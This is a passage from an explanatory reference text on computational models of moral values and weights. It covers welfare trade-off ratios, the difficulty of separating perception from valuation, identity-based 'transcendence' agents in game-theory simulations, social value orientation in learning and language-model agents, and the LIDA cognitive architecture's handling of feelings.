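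In their first experiment, 30 participants made hypothetical choices about ten people they knew, including adversaries. When participants repeated a choice about the same person, the two answers correlated at 0.86. The average ratio was 0.86 for the person closest to them and −0.86 for the most distant. A negative ratio means participants would pay to make the other person worse off. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' equation cannot represent this hostility as it stands, because α is never below zero.

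A further experiment tested whether the ratio predicts how much people donate. Seventy-six participants used the slider for a named victim of the 2023 wildfires on Maui, then split $2 between themselves and a relief fund. The correlation between their ratios and their donations was between 0.35 and 0.45, depending on the version of the slider. The ratio therefore predicts some real generosity but leaves much of the variation in donations unexplained.

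Many people also dislike unequal payoffs, whoever gets more. Qi and colleagues represent this dislike with a second parameter, κ (kappa), which penalises the gap between the two payoffs. Someone with λ = 0.4 and κ = 0.2 would choose position 0.75 on a slider where she always receives more than the other person, and 0.17 on one where she always receives less. Inferring λ from either answer alone would give the wrong value, but the two answers together determine both parameters, because the dislike of inequality pushes the answer up on one slider and down on the other.

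People also seem to estimate these ratios in one another. In Quillien's *A computational framework for social valuation inference*, participants watched a partner's choices in a simple trade-off game and predicted the partner's other choices. Their predictions closely tracked those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Participants were also angrier at partners who appeared to value them less, even when those partners had caused them the same loss.

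### Machines that learn values from behaviour

AI researchers want machines to make similar inferences about their users. Methods that imitate human behaviour can learn to act acceptably without connecting any action to a value, so nobody can explain the behaviour in ethical terms. To avoid this, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues separate each agent's value system from the value grounding, which measures how much an event promotes a value, such as how much a route promotes safety. Their weighted rewards resemble Kim and colleagues' model.

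The separation is useful, but an agent's overall choices alone cannot determine both the weights and the grounding. If the machine halves the safety score of every route and doubles the driver's weight on safety, it predicts the same choices. The machine needs separate evidence about the grounding, such as people's answers about which of two routes is safer, leaving aside anything else they care about.

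People care about many things that never show up in their behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, a preference most people never have occasion to act on. De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring values from other values. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, a simple learner may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, while a better one would conclude that she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine helps.

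On this account, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Say flu is worth −10 to Miriam and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 40% to 10%. Being vaccinated is then worth 3 to her. If she believed she was already immune, vaccination would be worth nothing to her, though she would dislike flu just as much.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a Moral Machine respondent may save a doctor partly because doctors contribute to social welfare. If so, the weight on "doctor" also combines a value with a belief about what doctors do, and it may not apply to a retired doctor.

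### Dim perception or low weight

A person's choice alone also doesn't reveal what she believed when she made it. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. A similar ambiguity is the main obstacle to using moral weights as evidence that values shape perception.

Two delivery robots come across the injured dog, whose pain is 20 units. Robot P perceives animal pain at 0.4 of its true strength, so it records 8 units, which it gives full weight. Robot W records all 20 units but weights animal pain at 0.4. Both enter 8 in the final sum. If the delay counts as 4 against stopping, both stop, and if the parcel is urgent and the delay counts as 15, both drive on.

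Let *k* be the strength at which a robot perceives pain and *w* the weight it gives to what it perceives. The pain then contributes *k* × *w* × 20 to the sum, so only the product *kw* can be inferred from the robot's choices. More data of the same kind does not help. Fifteen million choices would give a very precise estimate of 0.4 but would not show whether it came from *k* or *w*. A Bayesian model could still assign a higher probability to one explanation, but only because its designer had assumed in advance that it was more likely.

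Agrawal and colleagues report a phenomenon in people's choices that they call "criminal dehumanization". Respondents could make these choices because they see a criminal as less than a person, as the name suggests, or because they see him as fully human but think his life counts for less.

Response times do not resolve the ambiguity either. Kim and colleagues found that 1,727 American respondents took longer over dilemmas in which their model gave the two options similar probabilities. They take this as evidence that the model describes how people resolve moral dilemmas. The finding does suggest that respondents compare the two sides and find close comparisons harder. But robots P and W have the same difference in value between stopping and passing, so both would slow down at the same dilemmas.

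The objection applies equally to agents built with a weight on others' payoffs, and to language models whose preferences researchers elicit by asking them to choose between pairs of options. Their choices may fit a set of moral weights very well, but a good fit is no evidence that the weights affect what the agent perceives.

### Finding tasks that separate them

The objection is strongest when the agent has to trade the dog's pain against something else in every task. A different task could separate P from W. If someone paid each robot for accurate estimates of an animal's pain, and the estimates had no effect on the animal, P would answer 8 and W would answer 20. If the robots instead had to say which is in more pain, the dog or a man whose pain is 10 units, W would choose the dog, and P would choose the man if it perceives human pain accurately. Asking them to rank several injured dogs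 would not work, because dim perception lowers P's estimate of every dog's pain by the same proportion and leaves the order unchanged.

These answers are also choices, so choices are informative about perception unless *k* and *w* enter the task as a product. Qi and colleagues separated λ from κ in a similar way, by finding sliders on which the two parameters had different effects. The lexical decision task has the same advantage with people, because the right answer does not depend on how much the participant cares.

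Evidence about attention is useful but ambiguous on its own. If people who give animals little weight are slower to notice an injured dog in a crowded picture, their values may affect salience. But they may also notice the dog just as quickly and look at it for less time because they lost interest. Evidence about memory is ambiguous too, since someone who left the dog behind may later remember it as less badly hurt because that makes the decision easier to live with. Experimenters would therefore have to test people's memory of the dog before they make a choice about it.

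People can also report what they saw, if researchers ask them about it. Participants in the German driving study rated general statements, such as that protecting oneself should come before protecting others. When Sivill included these ratings in the model, its accuracy rose to 85.5%, though this varied considerably between splits of the data. But the ratings concern priorities, so they help to estimate *w* rather than *k*. To estimate *k*, the experimenters would have had to ask how many people were in each lane or how old they looked, and even then an answer might express a judgement.

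Transfer to new tasks would be more informative, because a change in perception should affect everything a person does with what she perceives. If Ann perceives animal pain dimly, she should underestimate it when she guesses a vet's bill as well as when she decides whether to stop. If she perceives it fully but gives it little weight, her guesses should be accurate. Sivill applied Kim and colleagues' method to 20 other dilemmas, on subjects from coma patients to bear attacks. Accuracy rose as Sivill added features, up to seven, and then fell. But Sivill estimated new weights from new participants, so this tested whether the method transfers, not whether a person's values do.

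An engineer can look inside a machine to find where the reduction happened. If the robot's log contains 8 units of pain, the reduction happened before the final sum, and if it contains 20, it happened later. In a trained neural network, the numbers are unlabelled, and a factor of 0.4 could enter at many stages. The engineer would have to find the number that represents the dog's pain, change it and see what else changes. If the robot's description of the dog and its estimate of the vet's bill both change along with its decision to stop, the number is part of the percept. If only the decision changes, the number is part of the robot's valuation, however early in the network it appears.

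## Agents whose sense of self includes others

Psychologists have to infer moral weights from people's behaviour, but the designer of a software agent can set them directly, and anyone who reads the equations can check where they take effect. Deshmukh and Srinivasa (2022), in *Computational Transcendence*, designed agents that take account of others because others are part of their "sense of self". They start from the way people identify with a family, a country or a cause, and contrast this with "rational association", which lasts only as long as it serves one's own interests. A parent who identifies with her child counts the child's success as partly her own, and also counts the success of other children in her community, but less.

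An agent's sense of self has three parts. The identity set *I* contains everything the agent identifies with, including itself. The semantic distance *d* says how far each member of *I* is from the agent, and the agent's distance to itself is normally 0. The transcendence level γ, between 0 and 1, says how far the sense of self stretches. (It is a different quantity from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' γ.) If π(*o*) is the payoff that entity *o* receives in some outcome, the agent's utility in that outcome is

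*u* = (1/*Z*) Σ γ^*d*(*o*) π(*o*), where *Z* = Σ γ^*d*(*o*)

and both sums run over every *o* in *I*.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 identifies with a friend at distance 1 and a neighbour at distance 2. Its own payoff has weight 1, the friend's 0.5 and the neighbour's 0.25. If the agent receives 4, the friend 6 and the neighbour nothing, the agent's utility is (4 + 3 + 0)/1.75 = 4. At γ = 0 only its own payoff counts, and at γ = 1 all three payoffs count equally. Dividing by *Z*, here 1.75, makes the weights of the members of *I* sum to 1 but doesn't change which option ranks highest.

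With one other person involved, γ^*d* is the same as the welfare trade-off ratio λ. It cannot be negative, so these agents are never hostile. They also never care more about someone else than about themselves, unless the designer sets the distance to the self above zero. Deshmukh and Srinivasa mention this case but do not study it.

### A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The calculation below was made for this reference and uses the common payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If the other player is at distance 1, the agent's utilities, before division by 1 + γ, are:

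| The agent's choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3γ | 5γ |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + γ |

Against a defector, cooperation is better when 5γ > 1 + γ, which means γ above 1/4. Against a cooperator, it is better when 3 + 3γ > 5, which means γ above 2/3. An agent with γ above 2/3 therefore always cooperates, and one with γ below 1/4 always defects. Between the two thresholds, the agent does best by cooperating with defectors and defecting against cooperators. No value of γ makes the agent cooperate only with cooperators, a policy many people would call fair.

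Distance affects cooperation in the same way. An agent with γ = 0.8 cooperates with a player at distance 1, but at distance 2 the weight falls to 0.64 and the agent does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating.

Srinivasa and Deshmukh found a lower threshold of 1/3 in their version of the game, where the payoffs are 10, 6, 1 and 0, by assuming that the other player was equally likely to cooperate or defect. But an agent that knows the other player will cooperate still gets more utility from defecting until γ reaches 2/3. Two agents at γ = 0.5 would therefore both cooperate under the equal-odds assumption, even though each would get more utility by switching to defection if the other kept cooperating.

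The same assumption matters in a three-player game that Deshmukh and Srinivasa use to study collusion. If all three players choose H, each gets 6. If two choose T, they get 10 each and the third gets 2. If only one chooses T, that player gets 1 and the others get 6 each. If all three choose T, nobody gets anything. When all combinations are equally likely, a purely selfish player slightly prefers T, and one who identifies strongly with the "world" of all three players prefers H. But the world's payoff is the sum of the three players' payoffs, which is higher under collusion (22) than when everyone chooses H (18). Suppose one player has chosen T and another H. If the third chooses T, its own payoff rises from 6 to 10 and the total from 13 to 22, so even an agent with γ = 1 will join the collusion.

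Deshmukh and Srinivasa judge outcomes by the product of the payoffs, which is higher for H (216 against 200). But their agents maximise a weighted sum, and a large γ in a sum does not protect a minority.

### Forwarding other agents' messages

Deshmukh and Srinivasa also ran a simulation in which 100 agents in a random network pass packets of data, 200 in each round. The sender gains 10 if its packet arrives and loses 10 if an intermediary drops it. An intermediary that forwards a packet loses about 1 and gains only a share of the sender's payoff. At γ = 0, intermediaries dropped more packets than they forwarded. As γ rose, the forwarding rate quickly approached 100%.

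The payoffs almost guarantee this result. The intermediary's share is +10γ^*d* if it forwards and −10γ^*d* if it drops, so forwarding has the higher utility once γ^*d* exceeds about 1/20. The comparison with reciprocity is also weak. Agents in that version started with random forwarding rates and copied their neighbours. Nothing in this rule would have raised the average rate, and the network settled at about half of packets dropped.

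In a harder test, adversaries that identified with nobody replaced the best-connected 20% of agents. The remaining agents grew more distant from the adversaries, and the network still forwarded more packets than it dropped. But the adversaries received higher real payoffs than everyone else. The cooperators did better only when the count included their "virtual" utility, which is their share in the gains of others, including the adversaries. An exploited agent can therefore have high utility while it loses real resources, so its utility is a poor guide to whether it is being treated well.

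### Who sets γ and *d*

The designer chooses the identity set and the starting values, and can impose a minimum γ on every agent. In the simulation, agents then learned from each round, moving closer to neighbours that accounted for a large share of their utility and a small share of their costs, and further from neighbours for which the reverse was true. Identification therefore depends on returns, which makes it more like the rational association that Deshmukh and Srinivasa contrast it with.

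Once distances had settled, each agent compared the net utility it had received from others with the net utility it had given them. It put the difference through the logistic function and added a fraction of the result to γ. Because that result is never negative, the published rule can only raise γ, and bad treatment just slows the rise. Agents can therefore learn to identify with others more, but they can withdraw only by increasing distance. Agents that started with a low γ settled at around 0.6 on average, and those that started higher settled higher still.

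### Social value orientation

Psychologists have long measured the same trade-off as an angle, which they call social value orientation. If *r* is an agent's own reward, *r̄* the average reward of the others and φ (phi) the angle, the agent maximises

*r* cos φ + *r̄* sin φ

The ratio of the two weights is tan φ, which plays the same role as γ^*d*. The Prisoner's Dilemma thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 correspond to angles of about 14 and 34 degrees. At 45 degrees, an agent weights its own reward and others' rewards equally, which is normally the upper limit in Computational Transcendence. The angle can also rise to 90 degrees, where the agent values only others' rewards, or fall below zero, where it wants others to do badly.

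Researchers usually call people altruistic if their angle is above 57.15 degrees, prosocial down to 22.45, individualistic down to −12.04 and competitive below that. These labels can be misleading, because an agent at 25 degrees counts as prosocial but would still exploit a cooperator in the game above.

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave angles to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. They trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. In one game, Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In the other, HarvestPatch, a patch of apples dies for good if someone eats the last one.

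Instead of the weighted sum, McKee and colleagues gave each agent its own reward minus a penalty for any gap between its target angle and the actual distribution of rewards. Under the weighted sum, an agent at 45 degrees scores the same whether it gets 10 and the others get nothing or everyone gets 5. Their penalty applies to the first outcome, so the angle also represents a preference about how rewards are distributed.

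In Cleanup, populations of only selfish agents (0 degrees) or only prosocial ones (45 degrees) earned almost nothing. Purely altruistic populations (90 degrees) earned 564 on average, and mixed populations averaging 75 degrees earned 1,939. On an equality scale from 0 to 1, the altruists scored 0.41 and the mixed populations 0.87. The altruists wanted others to have the apples, but some agents still had to eat them, and a few specialised in doing so. In HarvestPatch, the altruists earned more than the mixed populations (1,553 against 1,168) but shared their earnings even less equally than in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues used altruistic populations to tune the size of the penalty, which may have disadvantaged the selfish and prosocial ones.

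In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) used the plain weighted sum and a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0. Among agents at −15, 0, 60 and 75 degrees, those at higher angles cooperated more. The researchers then trained a selfish newcomer against these agents, hoping it would learn to adapt to them. It adapted in two other games, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it learned to defect against everyone.

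Madhushani and colleagues explain that the agents had learned either to cooperate or to defect unconditionally, so the newcomer had nothing to gain from cooperating. The agents may have learned this because, in the one-shot calculation, none of their angles falls in the range where an agent's best choice depends on its partner. Two are below 14 degrees and two are above 34. Adding an agent at 25 degrees would probably not have helped, because it would have rewarded defection.

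Researchers have since given angles to language models. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gave each model a description of social value orientation and an angle to play by in Port of Mars, a game about maintaining a shared habitat. Models with higher angles spent more on the habitat. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) gave social value orientations to the leaders of simulated communities. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) calculated a model's distribution of angles from the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in the psychologists' test.

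An orientation can also shift with circumstances. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) classified 360 samples of models' written reasoning and found that the same models reasoned more prosocially as subordinates than as leaders. Subordinates have more to gain from cooperation, so the difference may be strategic. Either way, an orientation inferred from one role may not be an agent-level parameter, which should hold across roles.

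### Splitting a fixed sum

Identification with others does not make an agent fair. *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* tested this in a game where an allocator proposes how to divide a sum of 1 and a recipient accepts or rejects the proposal. If the recipient rejects it, both get nothing. When people play, the most common offer is around half, and recipients reject about half of all offers of 20% or less.

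An allocator that keeps *x* has utility (*x* + γ^*d*(1 − *x*))/(1 + γ^*d*). Each unit it gives away subtracts 1 from the numerator and adds back only γ^*d*, so at γ = 0.9 and distance 1 it still keeps everything. At γ = 1 it has no preference between any two splits. The recipient accepts whatever it is offered. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a modest weight on the other player can be enough for cooperation because cooperating increases the total, but here the total is fixed.

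The researchers therefore added a fairness threshold τ (tau), the share below which an agent regards an allocation as unfair. The agent replaces each payoff with a "perceived payoff" *v*(share − τ), where *v* is an S-shaped curve on which a shortfall lowers the perceived payoff more than an equal surplus raises it. The agent also applies its own τ to the other player's share. With τ = 0.5, a recipient very close to the allocator accepted only an even split, refusing larger offers as well as smaller ones. A more distant recipient accepted any offer of at least half. With τ = 0.7, most deals failed because the two players cannot both get 70%.

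In a second version, τ was set to 1 − γ^*d* instead of a fixed value, so agents demanded less from those they identified with more. This makes sense for a family sharing food, but not for strangers. An even split has utility *v*(0.5 − τ), which is negative whenever γ^*d* is below 0.5, so the recipient would reject half the money from anyone it identified with only weakly. Designers of learning agents have also begun to treat concern for others and fairness separately. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines a weighted sum of rewards with a separate preference for fairness.

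### Identifying with a value

The identity set may contain abstract concepts such as human rights, but the utility formula needs a payoff for each member, and frugality does not receive payoffs. Sama, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *An Identity Based Agent Model for AI Value Alignment*, solved this with a table they call a schema. Each row is a value, each column is something measurable in the situation, and the entries in a row add up to 1. Their example is a choice between a bus and a taxi in Bangalore:

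| Value | Cost | Time | Congestion | Carbon footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frugalism | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Idealism | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Individualism | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pragmatism | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

Idealism's payoff from a taxi ride is then 0.7 times the ride's utility for carbon plus 0.1 times its utility for each of the other three. These payoffs enter the original formula, weighted by γ^*d*. In another context, such as choosing a drink, the agent keeps its values and distances but uses a new schema, in which eco-friendly packaging might replace the carbon footprint. The schema resembles the value grounding of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, except that a designer fills it in by hand and all agents share it.

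Sama and colleagues simulated 500 agents in a social network, each with γ = 0.8 and random starting distances between 0 and 4. The bus cost 20 and took 47 minutes on average, while the taxi cost 300 and took 20. After every ten trips, an agent moved closer to any value whose payoff from those trips exceeded a threshold and further from the rest. Once the distances settled, 66.5% of agents took the taxi. The population identified most strongly with idealism, even though taxis emit more carbon per passenger than buses.

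The starting parameters partly explain this. The most distant value still has 41% (0.8⁴) of the weight of the closest, so an agent at distance 0 from idealism and 4 from the other values gives carbon only 31% of its total weight. At the opposite extreme, carbon gets 8%. Frugalism and individualism differed much more between bus and taxi users than idealism did, and starting agents closer to one of those two values produced the most lopsided populations. Sama and colleagues also gave agents a bonus for making the same choice as their neighbours, and larger bonuses made the population converge more on one form of transport.

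The learning rule is hard to defend as an account of moral values. An agent identifies more with a value when its recent trips have served that value well, so its values follow its habits. If someone who cares about the climate often takes taxis, and those trips score badly on idealism, the rule weakens her idealism. She might instead expect her values to make her uncomfortable with the taxis.

### Does distance change what the agent perceives?

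Deshmukh and Srinivasa describe semantic distance as "perceived", and one agent may feel close to another that does not feel close in return. Although this distance describes how close someone seems, the formula uses it only as a moral weight. For example, if an agent with γ = 0 and an agent with γ = 1 each cooperate with a defector, both record a payoff of 0 for themselves and 5 for the defector.

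An agent can perceive an entity outside its identity set, even though that entity has no effect on its utility. For example, an intermediary that does not identify with a sender still receives the packet and knows who sent it. Similarly, when the schema assigns a zero to a trip's carbon footprint, the footprint is still among the agent's inputs. The perceived payoff in the Ultimatum Game is harder to distinguish from perception, but recipients with τ at 0.2 and 0.7 both register an offer of 30%, and their different τ values affect only the utility calculation.

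A modeller could make distance shape perception by letting it affect how an agent interprets an ambiguous event. A neighbour might drop a packet out of selfishness or because its battery is low. Deshmukh and Srinivasa's agents record only the loss, but an agent could instead record "low battery" for a close neighbour and "selfish" for a distant one.

The reinforcement-learning agents are harder to classify. McKee and colleagues' agents process a small window of pixels through a neural network, and training adjusts the whole network to a reward that includes the angle. Two agents with different angles might therefore learn to detect different things, such as pollution in one case and only apples in the other. Agents with higher angles did leave for the river while more apples were still in view, but different priorities could also explain that. Researchers could check whether the agents' perception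 differs by showing both networks the same frames and testing how accurately a simple classifier can estimate the pollution from the early layers of each.

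## A cognitive architecture that attaches feeling to what it perceives

In Deshmukh and Srinivasa's agents, values affect only the utility calculation. An earlier, more detailed design also puts them into the agent's record of its surroundings. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) applies a cognitive architecture called LIDA to moral decisions. A cognitive architecture is a general plan for a mind that specifies its memories, how it chooses actions and how information moves between its parts. Wallach and colleagues argue that an agent could make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for every other decision.

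LIDA extends IDA, a program that negotiated with US Navy sailors by email to find them new postings. LIDA is based on global workspace theory, which the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. In this theory, the nervous system consists of many specialised processes running in parallel. Coalitions of these processes compete for attention, and the winning coalition's content goes out to all the other processes, which can then help to deal with it. Baars holds that this shared content is what a person is conscious of. Wallach and colleagues give LIDA the same process of competition and sharing but leave open whether a moral agent would also need conscious experience.

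### One cycle with the injured dog

LIDA runs in cycles that last about 300 milliseconds and overlap, so five to ten occur every second. In *Motivations, Values and Emotions* (2006), Franklin and Ramamurthy worked through one cycle in which a boy steps into a school corridor, sees a bully, feels fear and steps back into the classroom. A delivery robot built on LIDA would deal with the injured dog in the same way.

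The camera input first activates perceptual memory, a network of linked nodes that represent features, individuals, categories, actions and feelings. Each node has a base-level activation, which reflects how useful it has been in the past, and a current activation, which reflects how relevant it is now. A node becomes part of the percept if its total activation is above a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and the brown shape gives "obstacle" a current activation of 0.6 and "animal" 0.5. Two robots each have a base level of 0.5 for "obstacle", so both record an obstacle. The first has a base level of 0.6 for "animal", which brings the total to 1.1, so it also records an animal. The second has a base level of 0.3 for "animal" and reaches only 0.8, so it does not. The base level persists from street to street, so a value that raised it would change how the robot construes the dog.

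Feelings enter at the same stage. The node for an animal in pain might have a link to a distress node, which then joins the percept. Every feeling node has a positive or negative valence, and its activation measures the feeling's strength. Wallach and colleagues equate the strength of a value with the strength of the connection between a feeling and an object or situation. This connection is an agent-level parameter if it lasts, but it soon fades unless the agent attends to what it perceives.

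The percept then enters a workspace, where it retrieves memories. If the robot once saw a dog hit by a car, that memory adds its own distress. Small programs called codelets combine the percept and the memories into a model of the situation. A value could affect construal here too. A dog lying still may be asleep or hurt, and a distressing memory could lead the robot to represent it as hurt.

Other codelets gather parts of this model into coalitions, which compete for attention. One might contain the dog and the distress, and another the parcel and its deadline. Feelings add activation to their coalition. Suppose the dog's coalition has an activation of 1.1 without any feeling, the deadline's has 1.5, and distress adds 1.1 × *s*, where *s* is the strength of the link. The dog's coalition wins if *s* is above about 0.36. If *s* is lower, the robot has still recorded the injured dog but does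 not attend to it in this cycle, so the value has affected salience.

LIDA broadcasts the winning coalition to the whole system, including procedural memory, which stores action templates, each with a context, an action and an expected result. The context for "stop and call a rescue service" might include both an injured animal and distress, so the broadcast makes LIDA more likely to select that action, with the feeling of distress acting like a moral weight.

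The same link therefore affects both perception and choice. With a higher *s*, the robot would attend to more injured dogs and stop more readily for those it attended to. To separate the two effects, an engineer could compare the percepts and broadcasts of two robots given the same camera input.

Learning in LIDA depends on attention, which creates a problem for moral education. LIDA reinforces the representations that win the competition for attention, and those without enough reinforcement decay. A robot that overlooks injured dogs therefore has little chance to learn to care about them. Wallach and colleagues warn that negative feelings may also attach automatically to those outside the agent's immediate group and lead to prejudice. This would be an unjust way of seeing others in Murdoch's sense. They call the LIDA model itself morally neutral.

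### Rules and internal objections

Most of LIDA's decisions take a single cycle, but an unfamiliar situation can start a longer deliberation. Its design comes from the psychologist William James, who in 1890 described deliberate choice as a contest between ideas that propose, support or oppose an action.

Wallach and colleagues give the example of an employee who wants to copy her company's Photoshop software to her home computer. A proposer codelet brings the idea into the broadcast, which starts a timer. Copying is associated with stealing, so the idea retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal" from long-term memory. An objector codelet then brings the objection into the broadcast, which stops and resets the timer. A supporter, such as the thought that she would use the software for work, starts it again. If the timer runs out before another objection appears, LIDA will normally act on the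 proposal.

To prevent endless argument, proposals and objections lose activation each time they reach the broadcast, and the timer allows less time after each restart. A strongly activated proposal can therefore outlast a weakly activated objection, even if the objection is correct. Wallach and colleagues accept that time pressure may force the agent to decide before it has dealt with every objection, as it does with people.

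At first, a rule can influence this process only if something in the situation retrieves it. After many similar cases, however, the rule can become part of perception. LIDA may form a perceptual node for "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it", linked to negative feelings. This node can then enter the percept whenever copying might be tempting and inhibit the codelets that would propose copying. This resembles McDowell's silencing because the idea of copying never comes up. The inhibition would happen before LIDA selects an action.

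### What Franklin's group built

IDA was a working program, and Navy personnel staff who watched the tests commented, "IDA thinks like I do." But its designers had written its motivations directly into action selection as drives. Franklin and Ramamurthy stated in 2006 that feelings and emotions existed only in the conceptual model.

By 2010, parts of LIDA were running and others existed only as designs. The researchers had not yet designed attentional learning, through which an agent would learn what to attend to, or codelets that respond to morally relevant information, such as the facial expressions of people affected by the agent's actions. LIDA had no theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and intend. Wallach and colleagues present no test of a moral decision, and they say nobody could judge LIDA's moral abilities without building and testing the full system.

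Franklin's group later released a software framework for LIDA and used it to build agents that reproduced human results in laboratory tasks, including a reaction-time experiment. These agents had a perceptual memory and a global workspace, but the framework did not include feelings or emotions, and most forms of learning had been designed but not implemented. The experiments therefore tested the workspace but not the part of LIDA that would carry moral values.

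In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in language models. This alone does not show anything about values, since LIDA's workspace could share information in the same way even if an engineer deleted every feeling node.

### Affect as a learned estimate

Wallach and colleagues describe links between feelings and objects but do not say exactly what the strength of a link should represent. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, offers an answer from reinforcement learning, which distinguishes reward from value. Reward is what an agent receives now, while the value of a state is the future reward the agent can expect from it. Sotala suggests that the brain stores some of this information about expected reward as affect, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept. On this view, human values are concepts that have acquired affect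 through past rewards and that people now value for their own sake.

Affect can spread from one concept to another. Sotala gives the example of someone who becomes afraid of a street after an assault there. Suppose the assault has a value of −10 and each earlier step gets 90% of the value of the step after it. Walking down the street then has a value of −9 and setting out for it −8.1, although neither did any harm itself. Similarly, a person who fears snakes may start to avoid zoos, and later any situation in which someone might invite her to one.

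Affect also changes with circumstances. Rats usually dislike very salty food, but they start to want it when they lack salt, even before they have tasted it in that state. If human values work this way, the lasting parameter would have to include a rule for how the affect attached to each concept changes with the situation, not just a fixed number.

Unlike Wallach and colleagues, Sotala wants to define human values so that an AI system can learn them, for example by mapping a person's concepts and the affect attached to each. The system itself would not need feelings.

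The evidence for the account is suggestive. In one American survey, people's feelings about nuclear power predicted their support for it independently of their general worldview. But the survey could have found the same result if feelings influenced only people's choices, so it doesn't show that feelings affect perception. Sotala acknowledges that the account is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

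### Emotions when a value is under threat

Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, in *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation* (2013), give the agent an explicit list of values. Each value has an importance *r*, a degree *d* to which society shares it, and a set of conditions that violate it. If the agent believes that one of these conditions holds, the value is "at stake", and the agent adopts the goal of restoring it. It then estimates the emotions that each possible plan would produce:

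*u* = (joy + pride) − (distress + self-reproach)

Joy and distress depend on the agent's personal goals, while pride and self-reproach depend on its values. Battaglino and colleagues multiply each emotion by the plan's probability of success, *P*, and divide it by the plan's cost, *E*. If a plan achieves a personal goal of importance *I* but violates a value, and has no other effects, its utility is

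*u* = *P*(*I* − (*r* + *d*)) / *E*

In their example, Max wants a chocolate candy that belongs to Mary. Suppose the candy has an importance of 0.8, honesty has *r* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.5, and each plan has a cost of 1. Stealing has a 90% chance of success and a utility of 0.9 × (0.8 − 1.2) = −0.36. Asking Mary has only a 10% chance of success, but it violates no value, so its utility is 0.08 and Max asks. If *r* were 0.1, stealing would have a utility of 0.18 and he would steal.

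When every plan has negative utility, as can happen in a moral dilemma, the formula oddly makes the agent prefer the more laborious of two otherwise identical plans. If stealing cost 2 instead of 1, its utility would rise from −0.36 to −0.18, because dividing a negative number by a larger cost brings it closer to zero. Battaglino and colleagues had not yet implemented the model or tested its equations against human behaviour.

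After acting, the agent also judges others. It admires someone only if it attributes a moral goal to them, but it reproaches anyone whose action threatens one of its values, whatever their motive. It would not admire a passer-by who helped the dog only to win a bet, but it would reproach one who hurt the dog by accident.

A threatened value gives the agent a new goal, which a simple weight on outcomes does not do. But the agent checks its values against beliefs it already has. If the delivery robot believes only an obstacle is ahead, it finds no threat to the value it places on animals, and no emotion arises. In LIDA, by contrast, feelings can influence which parts of the situation reach the broadcast.

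### A map of what matters morally

An agent may also need help noticing moral situations. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) argue that many real moral situations are not obvious. They criticise the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, because it presents the moral situation ready-made. The Moral Machine does the same, since each dilemma specifies who is on the road.

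Their proposal adapts the saliency map, which robots use to decide where to look. A simple visual map calculates a score for each location *x*:

*S*(*x*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*x*) + … + *wₙFₙ*(*x*)

Each *F* measures a feature such as colour or orientation, and each *w* is the weight of that feature. A red object, or one at a different angle from everything around it, gets a high score. Berberich and Diepold want to add moral features, so that a person in need would also stand out. Two robots with different moral weights would then look in different places, because their values would directly affect salience.

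In one example, an elderly woman boards a bus. If there are free seats, nobody needs to do anything, but if every seat is taken, someone should offer her theirs. A plain weighted sum of "elderly passenger" and "no free seats" cannot represent this, because it adds the same amount for a full bus whoever gets on. The map needs a term that combines the two features.

A harder problem is that a robot has to recognise a passenger before it can register that she is elderly and needs a seat, whereas it can measure colour and orientation before it knows what it is looking at. The map therefore can't use her need to guide the robot to her in the first place. The robot could use rough cues, such as a slow walk or, for the dog, a limp, or it could make a first pass over the whole scene and then process whatever seems morally important in more detail. Either method could work, but rough cues would miss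 a dog that is lying still.

Berberich and Diepold suggest that emotions could supply some of the moral salience, since a feeling of care is quicker than reasoning about who needs a seat most. A machine could also learn what to notice from rewards, such as thanks for giving up a seat, or by observing people of good character. They admit that a system trained this way could hardly give reasons for what it attends to. The proposal does not include a working map.

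### Are the feelings only labels?

Montes and colleagues' complaint about "inert labels" could also apply to LIDA. If an engineer links "animal in pain" to distress with a strength of 0.8, the robot seems to have a "bad" label on a percept instead of on an outcome. Wallach and colleagues themselves raise a related doubt when they ask whether a symbol or formula for a feeling, without any bodily sensation, would influence the choice of action as fully as the feeling does.

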